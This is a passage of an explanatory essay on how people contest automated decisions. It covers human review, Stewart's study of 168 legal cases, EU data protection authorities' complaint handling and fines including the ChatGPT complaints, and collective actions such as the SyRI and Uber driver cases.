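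*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the human was better at the task than the AI, but was usually less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. AI has improved a great deal since then, so there may now be fewer tasks in which an unaided reviewer adds anything.

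Most of this research concerns people who see the software's advice before they decide. An appeal is more promising because the complainant can say what went wrong and send evidence that the model didn't use, such as the rent records in the earlier loan example. The Medicare reversals also suggest this, because whatever the reason for them, reviewers who overturn four refusals in five are not automatically approving the original decisions.

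Employers can take away this advantage. Potter describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days nH Predict had projected, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed off on denials in batches, at about one a second. Humans were formally involved in both cases. The Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators, which may show how free the coordinators were to disagree with the software.

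The volume of complaints is also a problem. The DSA bans platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone, and in January a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it enforces that ban (European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026). With 165 million complaints in two years, platforms had to decide about 226,000 a day, so any human who took part can't have spent long on most of them.

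### Evidence in 168 legal cases

Some challenges go beyond the organisation's own reviewers to a court or regulator, where evidence should count for more. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as employment, housing, health care and criminal justice. It recorded whether the people affected obtained evidence about how the system behaved, and whether they won. A win could be a judgment, a court order, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

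Of the 120 cases that had ended, 101 of the 109 in which the people affected had access to evidence succeeded (93 percent), compared with 1 of the 11 in which they did not (9 percent). That one success involved California's unemployment agency, which had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits and gave way after a public outcry. Detailed explanations didn't seem to help by themselves. The four cases in which the organisation gave one, but the people affected had no other evidence, all failed.

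A strong case can lead to both access to evidence and a win, so these figures don't show that access raises the chance of winning from 9 to 93 percent, as Stewart himself says. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases, and companies often settle when damaging documents are about to come out.

The way he gathered cases adds to the problem. Many came from regulators' published enforcement actions that had ended in settlements, consent decrees or formal findings. Regulators can generally demand evidence, so his sample includes many cases with both access to evidence and success, and omits investigations that regulators quietly dropped.

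Eleven cases is also a very small sample. Even if it were random, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from below 1 percent to about 41 percent. Another 17 cases without access were still ongoing. If all of them succeeded, the rate would be 18 of 28, or 64 percent. Some of the paper's tables also list 13 finished cases without access instead of 11.

Stewart classified every case himself. When he reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer on access in 47, but this shows only that he was consistent. In borderline cases, he counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which comes close to defining access as having a good case.

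Another researcher might well have classified some cases differently. Six of the failures with "full" access were suits against online platforms, which he says failed because of Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. But the Supreme Court rejected one of these, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, because the families of terrorism victims hadn't stated a valid claim that Twitter aided the attackers. The families had not yet obtained evidence from the company when the Court ruled.

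People without evidence rarely appear among the winners, and they probably couldn't show a court that a score was wrong. This fits the regulator's calculation described earlier, in which a complaint with documents was worth far more than one without. But we can't tell from these cases how many more people would win if the law gave everyone access.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes a right to test changed inputs on the system used to make a decision about you, so that people have evidence before they go to court. After a serious adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version. She could submit up to 50 variations of her application and see how the score changed, without seeing the model itself. The organisation would have to use the same version of the model as in the original decision.

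In his example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring system that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This would entitle her to an appeal in which the employer had to justify the difference, though it wouldn't automatically win her the job. A smaller change could also qualify, such as a shift of more than 15 percentile points in her ranking, as could at least three results that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

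Huang and Grote recommend similar, limited what-if questions. Stewart adds fixed thresholds and a standard set of 10 to 15 tests for characteristics such as age and sex, which would run on request. Someone who had never suspected age discrimination could then still find it. In the formula, the standard tests might raise both the share of errors that people notice and the share of challenges that succeed, though people who never asked for a test would still learn nothing.

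Companies could cheat by recognising test queries and answering them more fairly than real ones, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleanly during emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating tests differently, so even this individual right would need regulators to enforce it. As with explanations, a changed score may have a legitimate cause, so someone would still have to judge the employer's reasons.

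At least one job applicant has tested an automated hiring decision without any special right to do so. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's complaint against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, a woman over 55 applied with her real date of birth and was rejected. She applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. The commission alleged that the software had rejected more than 200 applicants because of their age, and in 2023 the company settled for $365,000. A loan applicant who tried this with a made-up income could be accused of fraud.

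## What do data protection authorities do with complaints?

A data protection authority that receives a complaint about a bank can demand the bank's documents, inspect its systems and order it to change how it scores everyone. But authorities usually try to settle complaints long before using these powers.

### From the inbox to an outcome

Ireland's authority, the Data Protection Commission, attracts more attention than most because Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI all have their European base in Ireland. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how staff deal with messages from the public. They generally start by contacting the organisation concerned, which often resolves the matter. If it doesn't, they check whether the message concerns the sender's own data and describes a possible breach, and whether Ireland is the right country to deal with it. Messages that meet these conditions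 go to a complaint-handling unit.

Staff at the Irish authority often try to resolve complaints amicably, for example by reminding a company that it must answer access requests. If that fails and the case is purely Irish, the authority can dismiss the complaint, give advice, order the organisation to do what the person asked, or issue a reprimand, a formal written finding that the organisation broke the law. Large fines come from separate inquiries that can take years.

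| Irish authority in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| New cases, including requests for advice | 16,160 |
| New cases that became formal complaints | 3,385 |
| Formal complaints concluded | 2,569 |
| Concluded complaints that had arrived before 2025 | 1,691 |
| Cases formally rejected or dismissed | 53 |
| Large-scale inquiries concluded | 4 |

In 2025, the authority concluded only 878 of the new complaints it received that year, about a quarter. Most people whose complaints entered the formal process in 2025 were therefore still waiting at the end of the year.

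The largest group of complaints under the GDPR, 42 percent, concerned access requests. The authority notes that most of these began with another problem, such as a falling-out with an employer, a dispute about money or poor customer service. It can close such a complaint once the company hands over the file, without examining whether a score or ranking was wrong. The person may still have to use the file to win the original dispute.

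Even an upheld complaint may change little for others. An employee of the Irish Prison Service complained that it had used security cameras to check their attendance. The employee had already admitted the conduct under investigation, so the prison service couldn't show that it needed the footage, and the authority reprimanded it. A reprimand goes on the public record and counts against the organisation if it breaks the law again, but it doesn't order the organisation to do anything. The employee's colleagues therefore benefit only if the prison service decides to change its practice.

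### What the EU's Court says complainants are owed

The GDPR gives authorities much discretion over how far to investigate a complaint, but three CJEU rulings have set some limits on it.

In December 2023, on the same day as its ruling on SCHUFA's scores, the CJEU decided case C-26/22. Two people had gone through insolvency and been released from their remaining debts. The public register deleted that information after six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected their complaints. It argued that a complaint was much like a petition, so a court could check only whether the authority had dealt with it. The CJEU held that courts must be able to review the whole decision, including its substance. It also held that a credit bureau can't keep such data longer than the public register does.

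SCHUFA cut the period to six months for everyone in spring 2023, while the case was pending. The litigation probably contributed to that change, which makes this one of the better examples of complaints leading to a general fix. But the authority had rejected the complaints, and the complainants had to sue to get further.

Case C-768/21, decided in September 2024, began when an employee of a German savings bank looked up a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and the data protection authority took no action against the bank, although the customer wanted it fined. The CJEU held that an authority must act when that is necessary to remedy a breach, but need not impose a fine or any other measure if the organisation has already fixed the problem and taken steps to prevent it from happening again. Complainants can therefore insist on a proper investigation,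 but they cannot require the authority to punish the organisation.

Austria's data protection authority refused to handle a complaint from a man who had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months. In January 2025, in case C-416/23, the CJEU held that an authority can't treat complaints as excessive because of their number alone. The authority can refuse them or charge a fee only if it shows that the person has abusive intentions.

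These rulings work fairly well for oversight. An authority that had to punish every proven breach would have less time for the serious ones, and a court can correct an authority that dismisses a complaint without examining it properly. But the court can act only if someone brings a case, and most people with a grievance about a credit record won't.

### When the company is based in another country

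If a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European establishment usually leads the case. Complainants can still write to the authority in their own country, which passes the complaint on. *Clarity in action*, the 2025 annual report of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes this procedure, known as the one-stop shop. The lead authority investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision.

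The one-stop shop helps oversight because one decision can change a service throughout Europe. But the authority that received the complaint no longer controls how quickly the case moves. In 2025 the authorities started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and reached 572 final decisions. The EDPB did not have to settle any disputes that year, which it regards as a sign of growing consensus.

Earlier disputes took years. noyb complained about Meta's use of personal data on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. The EDPB later told the Irish authority to investigate Meta's handling of sensitive data as well. The Irish authority challenged the EDPB's power to require this and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025, almost seven years after the complaint.

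Complainants have also had to go to court to see the evidence in their own cases. In July 2025 the General Court held that a complainant could have a right to see the EDPB's file even if the decision hadn't gone against her. The European Commission has appealed.

### ChatGPT and two wronged men

Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who chairs noyb, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told him this was impossible. On 29 April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on his behalf. It also objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed where the false date came from.

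According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May and said that otherwise it would send the complaint to Ireland. In June OpenAI answered Schrems's access request, though noyb thought the answer incomplete. In September the Austrian authority concluded that the case was not for Austria alone. The Irish authority passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed it, and noyb still listed it as pending that December.

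When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened (Fortune, 2025). On 20 March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the false statement and adjust the model so that it stopped producing inaccurate results.

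By 30 June 2025, this complaint had also reached the Irish data protection authority. In October 2026, Jansen confirmed in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the authority was handling it. In late November, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending, and the latest entry in its log was from June 2025.

ChatGPT had stopped making the false claim about Holmen by the time noyb announced the complaint. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb linked the change to an update that let ChatGPT search the internet when someone asked about a person. That update probably helped many people, but Holmen's complaint can't have caused it. noyb and Holmen still worried that the false story might remain in the model.

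The complainants can still get a ruling from the authority on whether a company may offer a system that sometimes invents facts about real people, and on what the company must do when someone objects. Such a ruling would matter for every developer of language models, but OpenAI will probably have replaced the models behind both complaints long before the authority issues it.

At least one complaint about OpenAI has led to a decision (Data Protection Commission, 2026). A person sent OpenAI an access request in June 2023 and complained to the Dutch authority that October. The Dutch authority took six months to transfer the file to Ireland, and the decision came more than two years after the complaint.

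### Italy's fine for OpenAI

Italy's authority acted faster, temporarily banning ChatGPT's use of Italians' data in March 2023, ten days after a security fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI made changes to get the ban lifted. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The authority had found, among other things, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis.

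A court in Rome annulled the Italian authority's fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, explains that the judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024, and a 2019 EDPB opinion required any case still unfinished at that point to move to Ireland. The Italian authority adopted its decision nine months too late. Other authorities with open cases had sent their files to Dublin.

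The judgment also cancelled an order that OpenAI run a six-month information campaign in Italian media. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the authority had already removed the decision from its website.

The rule that led the judge to overturn the fine sensibly aims to spare companies from facing 30 regulators with 30 different views of the same product. But it also lets a company change its regulator in the middle of a case by opening an office. The judge made no finding that OpenAI intended this. Italy's early ban, which the judgment did not concern, did lead OpenAI to make changes in 2023 to get the service back online.

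### How often a case ends in a fine

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) analysed official statistics for 2018 to 2023 and found that, on average, 1.3 percent of the cases before data protection authorities ended in a fine. Slovakia had the highest rate, 6.84 percent, followed by Bulgaria with 4.19 percent. The Netherlands had the lowest, 0.03 percent, or about one case in 3,300. France was at 0.10 percent and Ireland at 0.26 percent.

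noyb is not a neutral observer. It brings cases for a living and criticises authorities that decide against it or don't decide at all. The figures come from the authorities, but noyb chose what to count, and its comparison with speeding fines in Spain, where police issued 3.7 million in 2022, isn't very fair. A speed camera records a violation automatically, while a complaint may turn out to be unfounded.

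The authorities also count cases differently. In the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2021), Sweden reported only 53 national enforcement cases for 2019, despite receiving 3,292 complaints, because it counted only formal investigations. The survey let authorities include tips, and the Netherlands reported 26,895 cases that year, almost three times its 9,167 complaints. An authority that counts every tip will have a low fine rate even if it fines as many companies as its neighbours. If similar differences remained in the later statistics, the ranking of countries means little, but fines are rare under any plausible way of counting.

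A complaint can also be useful without leading to a fine. The law firm Linklaters describes a complaint about Arriva, a Dutch public transport company that permanently filmed bus drivers at work. The Dutch authority agreed measures with Arriva instead of fining it. The company had to adjust the cameras, rewrite its internal rules and give staff new instructions. One complaint changed working conditions for all the drivers on those buses, but under noyb's measure it would count as a case without a fine.

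The Irish authority makes a similar argument in reply to those who judge it by its punishments. It says an amicable resolution is often best for the individual when the risk is low or the parties have simply misunderstood each other. It reported 163 such resolutions in cross-border cases in 2025. It also points to €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018 and to its policy of putting resources where they will benefit the most people.

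Quick settlements are a reasonable use of staff time when a shop has forgotten to answer an email. They work less well when a scoring model is faulty, because the company can satisfy the complainant without fixing the model. The number of settlements does not show how many led to changes like Arriva's.

noyb's criticism of delays is better supported. Its *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023) reported that authorities had not decided 85.9 percent of noyb's more than 800 cases, and that only 3.9 percent had ended in a legal finding. By October 2026, noyb listed 408 of 890 cases (46 percent) as pending. The drop may overstate progress, because cases also leave the pending list when they are settled or withdrawn.

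noyb's own cases account for €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023, almost 40 percent. Most of that came from two cases against Meta, in which the EDPB had to intervene before the Irish authority imposed the fines. This is good evidence that complaints can lead to serious penalties, at least when an organisation with staff and lawyers brings them. An applicant with a refusal letter is unlikely to pursue a case through two authorities and the EDPB.

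### The fines of 2025

Authorities imposed about €1.15 billion in fines in 2025. The text of the EDPB's report puts the total at €1.146 billion, but its country figures add up to €1.161 billion. Ireland and France account for almost 88 percent of the larger sum.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
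| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,300 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €870 |
| Portugal | 2 | €47,500 | €23,750 |
| All 30 countries | 2,161 | €1.161 billion | €537,000 |

A few cases account for most of the money. TikTok's fine for sending European users' data to China makes up €530 million of the Irish total. Fines against Google and Shein over cookies and advertising make up most of the French total. In Germany, one telecoms company received two fines totalling €45 million, and the other 497 fines averaged about €6,300.

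Very few of the cases that the EDPB highlights involve automated decisions. In one that does, a financial company in Hamburg used software that rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit ratings. When the customers asked why, the company didn't explain the decisions properly, and the authority fined it €492,000. This case is the closest real example of the refused loan applicant, and it shows that an authority will sometimes punish a company for a bad explanation. The only outcome the EDPB lists is the fine, with no order to change how the software makes decisions.

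Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines. PPC Land reports that defendants must submit paper originals and duplicates, which staff then scan and return, and that the authority has asked parliament for a simpler procedure.

### Would a 1.3 percent risk deter anyone?

Suppose a company cares only about money and can gain *G* by breaking the law. If it expects a fine of *F* with probability *p*, breaking the law doesn't pay when

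*p* × *F* > *G*, or *F* > *G* / *p*.

With *p* = 0.013, the fine must be more than 77 times the gain. If a bank saves €100,000 by not testing its scoring model for errors, the fine would have to be about €7.7 million.

The GDPR caps fines for the most serious breaches at €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €400 million. Even if every company caught received the maximum fine, a 1.3 percent risk of being caught would deter this company only from breaches that gain it less than €5.2 million (1.3 percent of €400 million).

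This calculation depends on several assumptions, and some of them are clearly wrong.

This calculation assumes that a breach is as likely to end in a fine as a case is. Most breaches never become cases, because nobody notices or complains. If only one breach in ten leads to a case, the chance of a fine falls to 0.13 percent and the fine must exceed 770 times the gain. Some cases, however, involve no breach. If half of all complaints are unfounded, the chance of a fine in the rest is 2.6 percent, and a fine of 38 times the gain is enough.

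It also assumes that every company faces the same risk. A breach that affects millions of people will attract campaign groups and journalists, so Meta can expect a much higher chance of a fine than a furniture shop. A country's fine rate alone is also a poor measure of deterrence. Slovakia fined most often but by small amounts. Multiplying its rate for 2018 to 2023 by its average fine in 2025 gives an expected penalty of about €59 per case, against roughly €345,000 in Ireland. The Irish figure comes almost entirely from TikTok, however, and would be of little concern to a small Irish firm.

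Companies also face costs other than fines. They pay lawyers and lose customers, and an order to change a system can cost more than a fine. Suppose one case in ten leads to an order that costs the bank €500,000 to carry out. The expected cost is €50,000, which halves the fine needed to deter the bank, to about €3.8 million.

Finally, a company may pay late or not at all. PPC Land quotes noyb as saying that only 0.6 percent of the Irish authority's fines were collected. Much of the remaining money is delayed rather than lost, because Irish fines become payable only once a court confirms them, and companies have appealed against billions of euros' worth. Multiplying this percentage by the earlier one would therefore understate the effect of fines. Delay still weakens deterrence, since the managers responsible may have left by the time the company pays.

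In a noyb survey of data protection staff, 67.4 percent said that a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5 percent said that even fines against other organisations would have an influence. This suggests that one large fine can affect many companies, an effect the formula leaves out. However, the respondents have an interest in their managers taking data protection seriously, and nobody checked what the companies did after a fine.

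The figure of 77 is therefore not a reliable estimate for any particular company. The calculation is more useful for showing how an authority could raise the expected penalty. Making fines ten times as likely would raise it as much as making them ten times as large, without running into the GDPR's cap on the size of fines.

### Complaints written by chatbots

Complaints are rising steeply, and officials attribute much of the rise to AI. The Irish authority's new cases rose 45 percent in 2025, from 11,091 to 16,160. It concluded 11,734 cases, 12 percent more than the year before, but this was still about 4,400 fewer than it received. Contacts in early 2026 were 60 percent above their 2024 level, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026), which reported a talk by Paul McDonagh-Forde, an official of the authority. He said that other European authorities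 were seeing the same trend.

German and Dutch figures support him on the increase.

| Authority | Complaints in 2025 | Rise on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland (formal complaints) | 3,385 | 27% |
| Netherlands (formal written complaints) | 5,077 | 93% |
| Hesse | 6,070 | 58% |
| Baden-Württemberg | 7,673 | over 90% |

The Irish figure of 45 percent also includes requests for advice. Formal complaints rose by 27 percent, which is a large increase but considerably smaller than headlines about a "surge in complaints" suggest.

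The evidence that chatbots are responsible for the rise in complaints is mostly anecdotal. The Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reported that Irish staff can tell when people paste in a chatbot's whole reply, including the question they asked. In Hesse, chatbots often refer people to the authority as a free source of help, according to heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*. But none of these authorities has published the share of complaints that AI helped to write. Other causes also contribute. In the Netherlands, one data breach at a medical laboratory led to more than 400 complaints.

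A chatbot could greatly help people who wouldn't otherwise have complained. Unlike a simpler complaint form, it can help someone before she knows she has a grievance. If she pastes in a refusal letter, for example, she can learn that software may have made the decision and that she can ask for a human review. A chatbot can also write a formal letter for someone who finds that difficult. It is unknown whether the new complainants are poorer or less educated than the old ones.

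However, long, confident letters take time to read and are often wrong about the law. The Irish authority warns that AI tools can produce inaccurate or invalid requests, which then make it harder for people to exercise their actual rights. Dale Sunderland, one of its three commissioners, advises people to "submit something short and to the point". About a quarter of the authority's 295 staff, or some 74 people, deal directly with complaints. They handle 16,160 new cases a year, or about 220 each.

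More complaints can also make each one less informative. In the earlier invented example, a complaint raised the chance that a scoring system was faulty only from 10 percent to 13 percent. Suppose that, with chatbots, 95 percent of faulty systems and 90 percent of sound ones draw at least one complaint a year. The chance of a fault, given a complaint, is then

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105,

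so a complaint tells the regulator almost nothing by its mere existence.

Counting complaints by company or industry can recover some of that information. In Hesse, where SCHUFA has its headquarters, complaints about credit bureaus more than tripled in a year, from 503 to 1,613, while complaints overall rose by 58 percent. Chatbots alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Publicity about the SCHUFA lawsuits may have contributed, but the increase is a good reason to inspect the bureaus even if many of the complaints are poor.

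### Choosing which complaints to pursue

Data protection authorities were short of staff before AI chatbots came into wide use. In the EDPB's 2021 survey, 86 percent said they didn't have enough people, and the Dutch authority admitted that it hadn't handled all its complaints in a reasonable time or to a satisfactory standard. Staffing at the German state authorities has hardly changed since, and Alexander Roßnagel, who heads the one in Hesse, has said it will be difficult to avoid setting priorities and taking longer over cases.

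The Irish authority sorts cases by risk and has a fast-track unit for those it can resolve early. The Dutch authority tries quick measures first, such as explaining the rules or mediating. When deciding whether to investigate more fully, it considers how much the problem affects society and whether it is structural.

This kind of sorting disadvantages people with unusual grievances, but it can make complaints much more useful for oversight. The Dutch authority received over 400 complaints and tips about tracking software in 2025 and sent warning letters to more than 200 organisations about their cookie banners. After many complaints about unanswered access requests, it opened a formal investigation into compliance with the right of access in early 2026 and planned to consider whether it needed to start issuing fines. In both cases, it used complaints to identify a common problem and then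 pursued that problem, including at organisations that might never have drawn an effective complaint.

An authority can't simply drop the rest, because the CJEU has ruled that it must examine each complaint with care, and a court can review the result. The Dutch authority faced 83 new appeals in 2025, a record and 73 percent more than in 2023. Defending the closure of small cases takes its lawyers' time away from structural ones. But letting authorities ignore complaints that seem unimportant would also be risky, since a fault that affects thousands of people may first appear in a single unusual complaint.

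### New deadlines from April 2027

Regulation 2025/2518, which the EU adopted in late 2025, sets common rules for cross-border complaints and applies from 2 April 2027. The EDPB is preparing a plan to help authorities implement it.

The lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate and propose a decision, and can take up to 12 months more in the most complex cases. A simplified procedure for straightforward cases has a 12-month limit. Counted from June 2025, when Ireland was already leading Holmen's case, the 15 months would end in September 2026, or in September 2027 with the full extension. Objections from other authorities and a dispute before the EDPB could add months.

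The regulation also sets out what a complaint must contain, so that an authority in one country can't reject a complaint as incomplete when an authority in another would accept it. It gives complainants and companies clearer rights to state their views before a decision.

Authorities will be able to close a case early if the company has ended the breach and the complainant doesn't object. For someone who only wants her file, this is a clear improvement on waiting two years for a formal decision. It could also free staff for harder cases. But a company that answers access requests only after a complaint could use early closure repeatedly, correcting each case without changing its general practice. Authorities can investigate without a complaint, so they could prevent this by recording which companies keep settling and investigating them.

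## Can people do together what they cannot do alone?

Someone who doesn't want to wait for a data protection authority can sue the bank herself, but a lawsuit over one refused loan rarely makes financial sense. Suppose she was refused because of the penalty for moving house, and borrowing from a more expensive lender cost her an extra €300. To show that the penalty was unjustified, she would need a lawyer and an expert on scoring models, who together might charge €20,000. Even if she won, the bank could pay her the €300 and keep using the model.

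### How many claimants make a case worthwhile

An expert does much the same work for one applicant as for thousands, so people with the same grievance can share the cost. Let *n* be the number of claimants, *L* the loss each one suffered, *q* their chance of winning, *F* the fixed cost of the case and *c* the extra cost of handling each claimant. On average, the group gains by suing when

*n* × *q* × *L* > *F* + *n* × *c*, or *n* > *F* / (*qL* − *c*).

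Suppose a large case has a fixed cost of €200,000 and a 60 percent chance of success, and each claimant adds €30 in costs. If each claimant lost €300, the group needs at least 1,334 members to expect to cover its costs. A group of 5,000 could expect to recover €900,000 at a cost of €350,000. The bank would risk paying €1.5 million, which gives it a much stronger reason to fix the model than a single €300 claim.

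A litigation funder often pays these costs before the court decides, in return for a share of any award. With a 25 percent share, the funder can expect €45 per claimant and spends €30, so it needs 13,334 claimants to recover the fixed cost. The group of 5,000 has a claim worth bringing but wouldn't get funding on these terms.

The size of the group depends heavily on whether people must opt in or opt out. An opt-in action covers only those who sign up, while an opt-out action covers everyone in a defined group except those who leave. If the model harmed 100,000 people and 1 percent signed up, the group would have 1,000 members, too few to justify the case. An opt-out action could include nearly all 100,000, but it would also bind people who had never heard of it.

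### Four ways to sue together

| Route | Who brings the case | Whom it covers | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 80 | A non-profit organisation | People who ask it to act or, in some countries, nobody in particular | Complaints and court orders, and compensation where national law allows, but only for people who asked |
| EU Representative Actions Directive | An approved body, such as a consumer association | Consumers, with opt-in or opt-out depending on the country | Orders to stop, and compensation |
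| Dutch collective action | A non-profit foundation or association | Dutch residents who don't opt out, and usually only those who opt in elsewhere | Orders to stop, declarations that a practice is unlawful, and compensation |
| US class action | One or more affected people | In claims for money, usually everyone who doesn't opt out | Court orders and compensation |

The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, covers breaches of both the GDPR and the AI Act. An organisation seeking an order to stop a breach doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault. But the directive protects people as consumers, so it probably doesn't cover job applicants and self-employed drivers. It also bars funders from steering a case against the consumers' interests or financing a case against their own competitors.

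Dutch organisations have been able to seek court orders for decades and claim damages since January 2020. Judges check an organisation's finances and governance before letting it proceed. In the US, by contrast, a company can often prevent a class action through its contracts. Many banks make customers accept private arbitration and give up the right to sue as a group, and the Supreme Court upheld such a clause in 2011.

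De Gregorio and Demková (2024) argue in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age* that Europe's growing number of remedies has made it harder to choose between them. An organisation with lawyers can work out which remedy to use more easily than a refused applicant.

### Four million iPhone users

Even when a company treats everyone in the same unlawful way, the law may require separate proof of how it harmed each person. Richard Lloyd, a British consumer campaigner, lost his case against Google because of this requirement. He sued on behalf of about 4 million people for tracking iPhone users without their consent in 2011 and 2012. He relied on an English rule that lets one person represent others with the "same interest" without asking them to sign up, and suggested damages of £750 each, or roughly £3 billion in total.

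The UK Supreme Court blocked the claim in *Lloyd v Google* in November 2021. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, which predated the GDPR, a claimant had to prove financial damage or distress. A court also needed to know how Google had used each person's data, since it might have tracked one user for months and another hardly at all. Lloyd tried to avoid proving either by claiming the same sum for each person's loss of control over their data, but the court held that the Act didn't compensate for loss of control alone.

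They suggested that a representative could first establish that Google had broken the law, after which individuals could claim their own losses. But winning the first stage would bring in no money, so a funder would have little reason to finance it. Earlier in 2021, the British government had also decided not to let organisations bring data protection claims on people's behalf without their authorisation.

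The CJEU also requires actual damage but interprets the term broadly. It has held that a well-founded fear of misuse or a brief loss of control over one's data can count, but a purely hypothetical risk does not. In September 2025 it ruled on a case against a bank that had disclosed a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone he knew. The Court held that annoyance or fear can be enough if the person proves it and shows that the breach caused it.

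These rulings help individuals more than groups, because 100,000 applicants won't all feel the same about a credit score. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made group claims easier in 2024, when it accepted that losing control of personal data is damage in itself and suggested that €100 might be appropriate compensation for data scraped from Facebook. But at €100 each, the group in the example would need 6,667 members instead of 1,334.

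American claimants have a similar problem. Software at the credit bureau TransUnion checked people against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers by name alone, and wrongly flagged all 8,185 members of the class that sued. In 2021 the US Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages, because the bureau hadn't sent the others' reports to any business during the period in question.

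### The case against SyRI

Organisations can avoid the problem of individual damage by asking a court to stop a system rather than award money. A coalition in the Netherlands did this with SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI combined official records, such as those on income, benefits, debts and housing, and used a risk model to pick out people for investigation. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods, and the law didn't require them to tell the people it flagged.

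The coalition included the Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights, NJCM, and several privacy groups. Two writers joined as individual claimants, and the trade union federation FNV supported the case. None of the organisations had to find someone who had wrongly lost a benefit because of SyRI.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the judges couldn't check whether the system discriminated. They held that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but the law lacked adequate safeguards, partly because the system was opaque. After the judgment, the legislation no longer had legal effect, and the government didn't appeal.

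This case passes the fourth test, whether a correction changes the system for others, more clearly than any individual complaint described so far. Residents who had never heard of SyRI benefited from the ruling. But neither they nor the judges learned how the model worked, and the court did not rule out another system with better safeguards. In 2024, parliament passed a broader law, which opponents call "Super SyRI", on sharing data to fight crime and fraud.

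### What Uber and Ola drivers won

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used their individual data rights as a group, starting with access requests that James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam of the App Drivers & Couriers Union helped to coordinate. One driver's file shows only his own trips and ratings, but many files together can reveal how a company sets pay or distributes work. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* calls the resulting lawsuits a "prime example" of workers using these rights unconventionally.

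Uber sent the drivers some files, but the drivers found them insufficient, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (data protection)*. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* explains that they sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that Farrar founded, supported the cases.

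UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an early win, a ruling that ordered Uber to take drivers back. The win was less informative than it looked because Uber had not appeared to defend itself, so nobody tested the evidence about how it had dismissed the drivers.

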